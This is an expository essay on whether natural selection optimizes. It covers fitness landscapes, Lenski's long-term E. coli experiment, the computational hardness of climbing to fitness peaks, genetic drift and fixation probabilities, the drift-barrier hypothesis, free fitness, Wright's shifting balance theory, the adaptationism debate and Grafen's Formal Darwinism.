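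High peaks are easy to reach because so many routes lead to them. Selection often can't follow a given direct route, because only 21% of those five mutations long, and 1% of those nine mutations long, rise in fitness at every step. But an average variant has about 1,200 shortest uphill routes to high peaks and only two to low ones. A typical low peak can be reached from 28 variants, and a typical high peak from more than 93,000. The number of peaks is therefore a poor guide to how good a design selection will find. The ecologist James O'Dwyer noted in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023) that this result wasn't guaranteed.

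Nearly a quarter of the simulated populations still ended on a lower peak, and real bacteria can do so too. The high peaks all have one of two similar amino acids at position 27 of the enzyme. Rodrigues and Shakhnovich (2019), in *Adaptation to mutational inactivation of an essential gene*, disabled the enzyme by replacing the amino acid at this position, then let the bacteria evolve. Three populations partly restored the enzyme with cysteine at that position, which produces only intermediate peaks in the landscape Papkou's team measured. The others lost the use of two more genes. This rerouted their metabolism so that they could grow with very little of the nutrient supplement they now needed, but they never stopped needing it.

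Nine DNA letters are also a tiny part of a genome, and other stretches may be harder to navigate. In *E. coli*, some proteins switch genes on or off by binding to short DNA sequences. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* maps these sequences for three such proteins and reports 2,154 to 2,453 peaks for each. Only 3% to 8% of the peaks regulate genes more strongly than the natural sequence. But height on these maps is the strength of regulation, which isn't always the same as fitness.

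### Twelve populations of E. coli

Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* tracks how long a whole organism keeps improving, which experiments on a single gene can't show. He started twelve identical populations in 1988, and *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* reports that they had passed 70,000 generations. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose. They also freeze samples regularly, so they can compete today's bacteria directly against their ancestors, a fixed standard of comparison that relative fitness usually lacks.

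Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, but it was still rising after 50,000 generations, so the populations had not reached a peak. In 2013 Lenski's group reported that a curve with no upper limit fit the data better than one that levels off, though neither curve can show what would happen over a much longer period.

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use for growth when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from that population's frozen samples to test whether this was a single rare accident. They got no citrate users from the ancestor or from samples of the first 15,000 generations, but later samples produced them significantly more often. At least one earlier mutation had therefore made the change more likely.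 It can't have spread for that reason, since none of its carriers could yet use citrate.

How rare the change is depends on the conditions. In 2016 another group obtained citrate users much faster by growing *E. coli* under conditions that favored citrate use more strongly. The long wait in Lenski's flasks therefore doesn't show that citrate use is generally hard for the species to evolve.

### Peaks that take too long to reach

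Wright thought selection would "easily" carry a species to the nearest peak, but Kaznatcheev argues that on some landscapes even this would take impossibly long. The following invented fitnesses, for three genes with two alleles each (written 0 and 1), show how a climb can become long.

| Genotype | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

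Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, so a population could climb through all eight. But 100 is also one mutation away from 000, so the population could reach it in a single step. If every beneficial mutation is equally likely to spread next, the climb takes about three steps on average. With $n$ genes arranged in the same way, the longest climb has $2^n - 1$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred genes, although the one-step route still exists.

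On some fitness landscapes, certain starting genotypes have no short uphill path to a peak. Kaznatcheev considers a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own allele and those of two other genes. He translates a puzzle that computer scientists know to be hard into such a landscape, so that climbing to a peak amounts to solving the puzzle. It follows that on some of these landscapes, from some starting genotypes, every uphill path to any peak has at least $2^{cn}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of genes and $c$ is a positive constant.

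Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no fast algorithm can find a local optimum in every problem of this type. If they are right, no evolutionary process could quickly reach a peak on all of these landscapes, even with sex, large mutations or chance.

Kaznatcheev published a fuller version of the argument in *Genetics* in 2019. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, he argues that populations on hard landscapes can keep improving without reaching a fitness peak, and that the advantage of each new mutation may shrink slowly, which would match results from long-term experiments.

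Newer work shows that climbs can be exponentially long even when genes interact little. If the network of interacting pairs has no loops, no climb is longer than $n(n+1)/2$ steps, or 5,050 for a hundred genes. But Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, construct a simple chain of small gene groups in which every climb from a certain starting genotype is exponentially long. A computer given the whole network could find the best genotype quickly by other methods, so the obstacle on these landscapes is the restriction to immediately beneficial steps.

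Other landscapes are provably easy. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a class in which the genes can be ordered so that the best allele of each depends only on the genes before it. Random beneficial mutations reach the peak quickly on all of these landscapes, but always taking the step with the largest gain can require exponentially many steps on some of them.

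The hardness results concern worst cases, and nobody has shown that the landscape of any real organism is among them. Kaznatcheev defends this focus by arguing that biologists have no good evidence for the average landscapes they usually assume. The results also describe what happens as the number of genes grows without limit, so they don't give the number of steps a particular species would need. Finally, they assume a fixed landscape that doesn't depend on what other organisms do. Kaznatcheev acknowledges that this is realistic only over fairly short periods, because organisms change their own environment.

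Lenski's experiment is consistent with the argument but doesn't favour it strongly. By one estimate that Kaznatcheev cites, as few as 100 beneficial mutations spread through a population in the first 20,000 generations, or one every 200 generations. At that rate, a population with 1,000 independent improvements available would keep gaining fitness for 200,000 generations even on a perfectly smooth landscape. Kaznatcheev also grants that the bacteria may be moving from one easily found peak to another.

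A very long climb must also consist mostly of very small gains, unless fitness can grow enormously. If fitness at most doubles and every step adds at least 0.1%, the climb can have at most 693 steps. If it had a million steps, the average gain would be less than one part in a million, and chance easily outweighs differences that small. The complexity argument is therefore a serious objection to MAX-A and MAX-C as descriptions of real populations, since both describe populations at an equilibrium they may never reach. It is a weaker objection to the claim that selection produces good designs, because a population can improve a great deal without reaching that equilibrium.

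### Can selection prepare for the future?

Selection also acts on traits that influence what later mutations do, such as the way genes control development. Evolvability is the capacity to produce useful variation. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution can improve this capacity much as a learning system improves with experience. Past selection changes how genes interact, which makes some combinations of traits more likely to arise than others.

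Suppose that in every habitat a species has occupied, animals ran best if their front and hind legs were equally long. Selection could favour a developmental system in which the same genes control the growth of both pairs, because animals with that system have fewer offspring with mismatched legs. If the species later moves to a habitat where longer legs are better, a single mutation can lengthen all four. Without the shared genes, this would take two mutations, each harmful alone, as in the example at the start of this section, so a valley would block the change.

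The usual reply is that this only exploits past regularities. The link spread because mismatched animals had done worse, and it would be a handicap in a habitat that favoured long front legs and short hind ones. This is correct, but all learning from experience fails when the future stops resembling the past. Watson and Szathmáry's argument doesn't show how a lineage could accept a loss now in return for a gain later, as a person with a plan can.

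In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) make the comparison with learning exact. The equation for how types change in frequency under selection has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating the probabilities of competing hypotheses, with fitness in place of how well a hypothesis predicted the evidence. In their simulations, each type uses its own formula to respond to changing cues such as temperature, and the best response follows a hidden rule. One of the most complex formulas always does best in a given generation, but it is usually a different one each time. Over many generations, formulas about as complex as the hidden rule take over. Selection can therefore favour formulas that fit lasting patterns over those that fit passing ones. Rappeport and Nitzan also find that selection favours simpler formulas when the environment changes frequently. However, all the formulas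 are present from the start, so the model doesn't show how selection would produce new ones.

Mutation rates provide a harder test, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful immediately, while the benefits of a higher rate come later. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that on fitness landscapes with many peaks, populations of self-replicating computer programs evolved mutation rates too low for the best long-term adaptation. It also mentions an earlier model in which selection instead keeps raising the mutation rate until harmful mutations drive the population extinct. That model appears to assume a smooth landscape, where beneficial mutations are easier to find.

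The immune system shows that selection can produce an effective search mechanism when the benefit comes soon enough. During an infection, certain immune cells mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply. Kaznatcheev notes that this process typically stops within days, after only six to eight changes to the DNA. Although the invader may be new to the species, infections are not, and an animal that fights one off benefits within its own lifetime. Selection can therefore favour the genes for this mechanism without foresight.

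## How much does chance limit selection?

Even a mutation that immediately helps its carriers can disappear, because its first carrier may die young or happen to pass on only the other allele. This kind of luck affects every allele in every generation, and the resulting change in allele frequencies is called genetic drift.

Suppose five birds carry ten gene copies at a locus, five of allele A and five of allele a, and the alleles don't affect fitness. We can model the next generation by drawing ten times from a bag with five balls marked A and five marked a, putting the ball back after each draw. The chance of getting exactly five A's is only 25%, and there is a 34% chance that A's frequency moves by 20 percentage points or more. The next generation draws from the new frequencies, so the changes accumulate until one allele has replaced the other, which biologists call fixation. An allele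 with a single copy has a one in ten chance of reaching fixation, because each of the ten copies is equally likely to be the one that all copies eventually descend from.

Drift is slower in large populations. The standard deviation of the change in an allele's frequency over one generation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/2N}$, where $p$ is the allele's current frequency and $N$ is the number of individuals. When two alleles each have a frequency of one half, the standard deviation is 16 percentage points in a population of five birds and about a third of a point in a population of 10,000.

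### The chance that a mutation takes over

Even in a large population, a new mutation begins as a single copy. If the number of copies it leaves varies at random around an average of one, it has a 36.8% chance of vanishing in the first generation. An advantage of 1% reduces this only to 36.4%. The chance that it has vanished after ten generations is 84% without the advantage and 83% with it.

The formula that biologists use most for the chance of eventual fixation, according to *Statistical Physics of Biological Evolution* (2012), is Motoo Kimura's:

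$$u = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

Here one copy of the mutation changes fitness by a fraction $s$, and two copies change it by $2s$. $N$ is the number of individuals in an idealized population of constant size. Real populations fluctuate in size, and a few individuals may leave most of the offspring, so biologists replace $N$ with the effective population size, which is the size of the idealized population that would drift equally fast. It is often much smaller than the actual population.

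For a mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of 10,000, the numerator is 0.0198 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the mutation dies out about 98 times in 100. It would have to arise about 35 times to have an even chance of taking over. A neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness, takes over once in 20,000 times.

In a population of 100, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% reaches fixation with probability 0.0041, compared with 0.005 for a neutral mutation. In a population of 10,000, its probability of fixation is about one in $10^{20}$.

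| Effect of one copy on fitness | Chance of fixation relative to a neutral mutation, N = 100 | The same, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 4.0 | 396 |
| +0.1% | 1.2 | 40 |
| −0.1% | 0.81 | practically 0 |
| −1% | 0.08 | practically 0 |

When $s$ is small, the relative chance depends only on the product $4Ns$. A mutation with an effect of $1/(4N)$ spreads 1.58 times as often as a neutral one if it is beneficial and 0.58 times as often if it is harmful. If the effect is a tenth of that, the figures are 1.05 and 0.95, so selection hardly distinguishes the two. Selection therefore can't act effectively on fitness differences much smaller than the reciprocal of the population size. In the previous section's million-step climb, the gains of one part in a million are close to neutral in any population well below 250,000.

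### Where improvement stops

Many traits, such as an enzyme's speed, could always be a little better, but each improvement tends to add less to fitness than the one before. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* models this kind of trait and finds that mutation and drift stop it from improving indefinitely, even though further improvement would always raise fitness.

The stopping point follows from a property of the fixation formula. McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, build their analysis on a simple expression for how much likelier a beneficial mutation is to take over than a harmful one of the same size. For Kimura's formula it is

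$$\frac{u(s)}{u(-s)} = e^{(4N-2)s}$$

Suppose that the first improvement to an enzyme raises fitness by 8%, the second by 4%, the third by 2% and so on, and that mutations that undo an improvement are 100 times as common as mutations that make one. Progress stops when an improvement is only 100 times as likely to become fixed as the mutation that undoes it, because the population then loses improvements as often as it gains them. In a population of size $N$, this happens when the next improvement would raise fitness by about $1.15/N$. A population of 100 would typically hover around the third improvement, and a population of 10,000 around the tenth. The best feasible enzyme is the same for both populations, and selection favours every step towards it, but neither population reaches the state that MAX-C describes.

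Small losses from drift also add up across traits. *Cryptic Variation between Species and the Basis of Hybrid Performance* gives the expected loss of fitness from drift around an optimum as roughly $1/(4N)$ for each independently varying trait in a population of size $N$. Stronger selection doesn't reduce this loss, because it keeps the trait closer to the optimum but makes a deviation of a given size reduce fitness more. With 1,000 such traits, a population of 10,000 would lose about 2.5% of its fitness.

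### Mutation rates and the drift barrier

The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why organisms mutate at all, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Michael Lynch's answer, the drift-barrier hypothesis, is that selection lowers the mutation rate until any further reduction would bring too small an advantage to overcome drift.

The advantage of a lower mutation rate is small because sexual reproduction soon separates an allele that raises the rate from the damage it causes. As *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains, most of the new mutations are on other chromosomes, so the allele's disadvantage comes from only about one generation's worth of them. Suppose an allele causes one extra harmful mutation in every 1,000 offspring, and each mutation lowers fitness by 1%. The allele's disadvantage is then one in 100,000. In a population of a million,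 selection would almost certainly prevent the allele from taking over, but in a population of a few thousand it would be nearly neutral.

The hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates span three orders of magnitude across all forms of life and fall as effective population size rises. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in 14 species for mutations that add or remove DNA letters. But *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* notes that the pattern is less clear among mammals, or even among vertebrates as a whole.

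The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Biologists usually estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so overestimating the mutation rate leads them to underestimate the population size. Other differences between species also complicate the comparison. Atlantic herring, for example, have a huge population and an unusually low rate of about two mutations per billion DNA letters per generation, but *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* points out that cold water may lower the rate too, by slowing the fish's metabolism.

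A more serious objection is about the level of the rates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates where the barrier should be for a range of species, using the same kind of data that went into the hypothesis. The figures below are mutations per million copies of the functional genome per generation.

| Species | Effective population size | Estimated barrier | Observed rate |
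|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.4 | 830 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.5 | 1,700 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 1,500 | 190,000 |
| Thale cress | 400,000 | 3,800 | 290,000 |

If these estimates are even roughly right, selection could lower all four rates much further before drift stopped it. One possible reason it hasn't is that accuracy takes resources. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* mentions the energy and the stretches of genome that organisms must devote to DNA repair. Selection would then stop where the burden of further accuracy outweighs its benefit, which would be an optimum under a constraint rather than a failure to reach one. The estimated barriers depend on the parameters assumed, but the evidence is still better for the claim that population size influences mutation rates than for the claim that drift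 alone sets them. The rule derived from Kimura's formula doesn't depend on whether drift alone sets mutation rates.

### Does a population maximize free fitness?

Although drift keeps populations away from the fittest genotype, they may still maximize something else. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, describe a population in which mutations are so rare that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arises. The population therefore jumps from one genotype to another. Suppose also that its size and the fitness of each genotype stay constant, and that any mutation is as likely as its reverse. In the long run, the probability of finding the population at genotype $i$ is then

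$$P_i \propto f_i^{\,2N-1}$$

where $f_i$ is the genotype's fitness. This follows from the ratio of fixation chances above. Jumps from one genotype to another balance the jumps back only if the population is more often at the fitter genotype by exactly that ratio.

Suppose that one genotype has fitness 1 and 1,000 others have fitness 0.99. A population of 100 would be at the best genotype only 0.7% of the time, because so many genotypes are only slightly worse. A population of about 344 would be there half the time, and a population of 1,000 more than 99.99% of the time.

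These probabilities are the ones that maximize free fitness:

$$F = \sum_i P_i \ln f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N-1}\left(-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i\right)$$

The first term is average log fitness. The expression in brackets is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over genotypes. It is zero if the population is always at one genotype and $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, if it is equally likely to be at any of 1,000. A population that is always at the best genotype has a free fitness of 0. One that is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 others has a free fitness of +0.025 when $N$ is 100 but −0.007 when $N$ is 1,000, so the smaller population maximizes free fitness by being at less fit genotypes most of the time. Yoh Iwasa had introduced free fitness in 1988 by analogy with free energy in physics, with $1/2N$ in the role of temperature.

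Real molecules show a similar imbalance. For the proteins that switch genes on or off, far more DNA sequences bind them moderately well than bind them best. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) describes a model of such binding in which small populations lose considerably more fitness than a model that ignored this imbalance would predict.

Free fitness meets one important condition for an optimization process, because it is a fixed score that rises reliably. *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013) states that it grows in any evolutionary process with an equilibrium and an unchanging fitness landscape. But the score applies to a set of probabilities, which describe many replicate populations or one population over a very long time. At any moment a single population in this model has one genotype, and its fitness often falls. Sella and Hirsh find that in the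 long run harmful mutations take over as often as beneficial ones.

The entropy term also favours whatever kind of organism the most genotypes can produce, regardless of how well designed it is. A gas fills a room for a similar reason: far more arrangements of its molecules are spread out than bunched in a corner. The principle therefore supports an optimization reading in the mathematical sense, but it supports the claim that selection finds the best design only in populations so large that entropy has little effect.

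The assumptions restrict it further. In *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014) give $8N^2u \ll 1$ as the condition for mutations to arrive one at a time, where $N$ is the population size and $u$ is the mutation rate at the locus. For a population of 10,000, $u$ would have to be far below about one in a billion. The herring's rate for a single DNA letter is higher than that, and a gene has hundreds or thousands of letters. McCandlish and Stoltzfus doubt that the condition holds widely in nature.

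Iwasa's more general approach doesn't require mutations to be so rare, but results of this kind are easiest to prove when each change is as frequent as its reverse in the long run. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) reports that this condition generally fails when a locus has more than two alleles, when recombination or migration is about as strong as selection, or when fitness depends on frequency. MAX-B also failed in earlier sections because of recombination and frequency dependence.

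### Can drift help?

Wright built his shifting balance theory on the idea that drift can carry a population across a fitness valley. (Engineers add random noise to some search algorithms for a similar reason.) In the theory, a species is divided into many small, partly isolated groups. First, drift happens to move one of them across a valley. Selection then takes that group up a higher peak. Finally, the group grows and sends out migrants, which spread its combination of genes through the species.

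Under Kimura's formula, a harmful mutation is more likely to take over a small group than a large population. The previous section described two mutations that help only together. Suppose one copy of the first reduces fitness by 1%. In a single population of 10,000, the first mutation has practically no chance of taking over. If the same 10,000 individuals live in 100 isolated groups, it has about one chance in 2,650 of taking over the group in which it arises. The second mutation would then be beneficial there. However, other slightly harmful mutations also take over small groups, almost as often as neutral ones do. A large population can also sometimes acquire both mutations without the first taking over beforehand.

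Fisher and the geneticist E. B. Ford objected in 1950 that large populations fluctuate too. They had studied a wild colony of scarlet tiger moths and found that allele frequencies changed more from year to year than random sampling could explain. They attributed the changes to selection that varied with the environment. They argued that if varying selection can push a large population off its peak, small groups have no special advantage. Frank points out that they denied only that major adaptations require small populations and drift, not that drift occurs or that subdivision can be useful. Wright later widened his first phase to include fluctuating selection. This answered the objection but made drift in the strict sense less essential to his theory. Frank suggests that Wright could still have defended subdivision by arguing that many groups can explore different combinations at the same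 time.

Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli published the best-known critique in 1997. They accepted that drift sometimes takes a population across a shallow valley, but found little evidence that all three phases had produced any particular adaptation, and thought that ordinary selection in large populations explained most cases more simply. They also argued that the first phase requires migration low enough that newcomers don't pull the group back to its old peak, while the third requires enough migration to spread the new combination. When the migrants interbreed with the locals, recombination breaks up that combination, leaving many of the descendants in the valley.

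Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that the critics had underestimated gene interactions and selection between groups. They cited experiments with flour beetles in which the most productive populations sent out the most migrants and average productivity rose. These experiments show that the third phase can work, but the experimenters arranged the migration, so the results don't show that wild populations are often isolated enough for the first phase and connected enough for the third.

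## Is it sound to treat organisms as optimal designs?

Drift, awkward ancestry and interactions between genes can all keep a population from its best feasible design. Ecologists know this, yet they usually begin by assuming that an animal is close to optimal and then work out what it should do. Whether that is sound depends on what they use the assumption for. In 2001 Godfrey-Smith separated three views that had all gone by the name of adaptationism:

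- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature. Selection is so powerful, and useful variation so plentiful, that biologists can predict and explain most traits from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about which questions matter. The apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology, and selection solves it, even if many traits have other causes.
- Methodological adaptationism is advice. Looking for good design is the best way to study an organism, even if the search sometimes fails.

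A biologist can hold any one of these views without the others. For example, someone who thinks drift caused most of the differences between genomes may still think that the eye needs explaining more than those differences do.

### The spandrels of San Marco

The best-known attack on adaptationism is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). It opens with the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where round arches meet at right angles beneath a dome and leave tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels, between them. Anyone who puts a dome on such arches gets these spaces, and the artists made use of them. But the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the arches to provide the spaces. Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists regularly made the same kind of mistake, out of "faith in the power of natural selection as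 an optimizing agent".

Gould and Lewontin criticized adaptationists for breaking an organism into separate traits and explaining each one by itself. The human chin, for example, may not be a separate trait with its own history of selection. It is where two growth regions of the lower jaw meet, and its shape depends on how fast each region grows.

Models can allow for such connections. In 1978 John Maynard Smith, answering earlier criticism by Lewontin, explained that an optimality model needs assumptions about which phenotypes are possible, what is maximized and how the trait is inherited. If two parts of the jaw always change together, the modeller should exclude phenotypes in which one changes without the other, and breeding experiments can show which parts change together. The complaint is fair against models that ignore these connections. It also counts against empirical adaptationism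 if strong connections are common, because biologists could then predict little from selection alone.

Gould and Lewontin added that adaptationists recognized only one limit on perfection, the trade-off between competing demands, and so treated even flaws as products of adaptation. This is less true of later work. Richard Dawkins, whom critics often treat as the typical adaptationist, devoted a chapter of his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype* to the limits on perfection, including history, time lags and a lack of genetic variation.

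Gould and Lewontin also criticized the assumption that every trait has a function. One palaeontologist had suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin accepted that it used them for something, but having a use doesn't explain why the legs became so small. They may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs.

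In 1983, Ernst Mayr defended the search for functions with the example of William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves. Mayr also argued that biologists have to try the possible functions first, because nobody can prove directly that a trait is due to chance. This is a good defence of methodological adaptationism, but it doesn't answer the point about origins. Harvey learned what the valves do now, and he could have learned it however they originated.

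The most damaging charge was that when one adaptive story fails, adaptationists find another. David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away. Before the females laid eggs, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their mates. When he repeated the test after laying, they attacked much less. Barash reasoned that a male gains from guarding his mate only while another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless, which Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after laying. When another team tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement females were scarcer in that species, so a male that drove his mate away would be less likely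 to find another, and concluded that both results fitted evolutionary theory.

The standard reply is Maynard Smith's account of optimality models, in which modellers assume that nature optimizes and test whether they have the right constraints, goal and pattern of inheritance. Replacing a failed assumption is then ordinary science, provided that the replacement is tested too. For example, someone could remove females from both bluebird species and see how quickly the males find new mates.

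But if no result could lead the modeller to give up optimality, a model that works isn't strong evidence that organisms are optimal. Maynard Smith's reply defends methodological adaptationism, while empirical adaptationism still needs separate support, such as a long record of models that succeed without revision.

Finally, Gould and Lewontin said that adaptationists neglect by-products, constraints and drift. The redness of blood, for example, is a by-product of haemoglobin's chemistry and need not have a function of its own. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, limits on how organisms can develop and on how one species can evolve from another are central to Gould and Lewontin's alternative to adaptationism.

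The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the architectural example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The triangular surfaces, which architects call pendentives, were one of several options. The builders could have put small arches across the corners instead, and Dennett thought they chose pendentives because smooth surfaces suit mosaics. On that view, the spandrels of San Marco were themselves designed. Gould answered in 1997 that biologists could use "spandrel" for any space a design leaves over.

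Even if Dennett is right about the cathedral, the colour of blood is still a by-product, and slightly harmful mutations still spread by drift in small populations. These facts count against empirical adaptationism but do little to weaken explanatory adaptationism, because haemoglobin itself carries oxygen very well, and neither drift nor being a by-product is likely to explain that. Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. Critics have accused them of attacking a position that few people held. Queller (1995), reviewing a book about the paper's prose, listed "caricature of the opposition" among the paper's rhetorical devices.

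### Betting on simple genetics

Even if a trait has a function and can vary freely, the way it is inherited may keep selection from perfecting it. Most optimality models rely on the phenotypic gambit, the bet that a model can safely leave out the genes. As Grafen explained in 1984, modellers reason as if each strategy had its own allele, each organism carried a single allele for the trait and passed it on unchanged, and mutation produced every feasible strategy often enough to give it a chance to spread. If fitnesses are constant, the fittest type then takes over, as the A cells did in the flask.

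Levin and Grafen (2019) called the phenotypic gambit, the assumption that genetic details can be ignored when studying adaptation, remarkably successful. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, had already cautioned that it is only a starting assumption and that genetic details often matter. The assumption fails for malaria resistance through the sickle-cell allele, because the fittest people carry one copy of the allele and their children may inherit none or two.

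Peter Hammerstein's comparison of evolution to a streetcar gives a reason to expect that such cases won't last. Suppose a population is at the sickle-cell equilibrium, with the mean fitness of 0.87 calculated earlier. A new allele that gave full resistance and did no harm in any combination would have a fitness of 1, so its copies would multiply by about 1.15 per generation while it was rare. More generally, if genetics alone keeps a population from reaching the best phenotype, a mutation that overcomes this constraint will tend to spread. Hammerstein argues that the streetcar can make its final stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where every organism's phenotype is a best reply to the others'.

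A population may wait millions of years for a beneficial allele that spreads. Suppose the allele arises once in every billion gene copies. A population of 10,000 people would produce it about once in 50,000 generations. Even with a 15% advantage, it would survive its first generations only about one time in four, so the population would wait about 200,000 generations, or five million years, for one that spreads. The wait would be shorter if the population were larger or if many different mutations could provide the same benefit.

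The optimization problem must also stay the same until the population reaches a long-term equilibrium. Birch quotes a warning from Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose results resemble Hammerstein's, that a population in a newly colonized habitat will probably be near a short-term equilibrium, not a long-term one. The streetcar theory therefore supports MAX-C, the claim that organisms at equilibrium have their best feasible phenotype, only for traits with flexible genetics and a stable history. We can't work out how many traits meet those conditions from mathematics alone.

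### Formal Darwinism

Grafen has looked for a justification that doesn't depend on the genetics of each trait. His Formal Darwinism project connects the Price equation, which describes changes in gene frequency, with a type of problem familiar from economics:

$$\max_{\varphi \in \Phi} f(\varphi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of feasible phenotypes and $f(\varphi)$ is the fitness of an organism with phenotype $\varphi$. Grafen (2008) points out in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that biologists can write the problem down without claiming that any population solves it. He also argues that the population geneticists' examples of falling mean fitness don't bear on ecologists' claims, because those claims are about individuals.

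The project needs two definitions. There is scope for selection if the average of some inherited score would change by the next generation. The score can be the frequency of a real allele within each individual, but it can also be a hypothetical number that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions. There is potential for selection if some feasible phenotype, once present, would spread.

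Suppose that ten birds each raise four chicks, and that one of them could raise five by nesting later. Give that bird a score of 1 and the others 0. If it switched, the covariance between score and number of chicks would be

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\delta = \frac{9}{100} \times 1 = 0.09$$

where $n$ is the number of birds and $\delta$ is the gain from switching. This is positive, so whatever the bird passed on would tend to spread. If no switch by any bird gives a positive result, then no bird has a better option, which is what it means for all of them to be optimal. Grafen's four links generalize this reasoning:

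1. If every individual is optimal, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
2. If all individuals fall equally short of the optimum, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is optimal.

The original proofs assume no mutation, that inheritance is unbiased, that all individuals face the same problem and that nobody's fitness depends on what others do. A 2006 version allows social behaviour if inclusive fitness replaces the individual's own reproduction. Frequency dependence is harder to include. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggest treating the current mix of phenotypes as part of the environment, but then the optimum may change from one generation to the next.

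The links don't prove MAX-C because, as Birch shows, having "neither scope nor potential" for selection is not the same as being "at a stable equilibrium". At the sickle-cell equilibrium, allele frequencies stay constant, but people still differ in fitness. Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte had noticed that whenever individuals differ in fitness, some imaginary score matches the differences, so there is scope for selection even if no real allele is changing in frequency. A population can also have neither scope nor potential without being at a stable equilibrium. If everyone carried one sickle allele, all would be equally fit and none could do better, but half of their children would be homozygotes, so the population would move away from that state at once.

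The links also hold in populations that are far from optimal and never get any closer. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, each type spreads because it is fitter than average, as the third link requires, but the population keeps cycling through the same types. The links therefore don't show whether a population is approaching an optimum.

Grafen himself pointed out several of these cases. He also conceded in 2008 that the links don't establish when a population can be expected to be optimal, which would require further assumptions about how it changes. Yet in 2014 he wrote of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch considers this an overstatement, and the examples support him. The streetcar theory can't justify that expectation here, because it relies on new mutations, which Grafen's proofs exclude. Formal Darwinism does make the ecologists' claim much clearer,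 and it may help settle which quantity should be called an individual's fitness.

### Is inclusive fitness the right quantity?

For social animals, Grafen's candidate is inclusive fitness. In the simplest case, Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping if

$$rb - c > 0$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. Levin and Grafen object to using plain offspring number instead, because no animal could be designed to maximize it. It depends partly on how much help others happen to give, which the animal doesn't control.

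Offspring number is also hard to use in the field. In the earlier example, where a bird gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more, an allele for helping would spread. But helpers raise fewer chicks than bystanders do, so comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that selection opposes helping. Some of the extra chicks belong to siblings who carry the allele but had no chance to act on it, and an observer could identify those siblings only by knowing their genes. Applying Hamilton's rule requires only the costs, the benefits and the relatedness.

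This simple accounting requires that the effects of different actions add up. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it is unclear which of them caused the surplus. Levin and Grafen reply that the difficulty nearly disappears when mutants differ only slightly from everyone else. Suppose that a mutant and its brother each cooperate on 51% of occasions instead of 50%. Each acts differently from normal one time in a hundred, but both do so on the same occasion only one time in 10,000, so it hardly matters who gets the credit for their combined effect.

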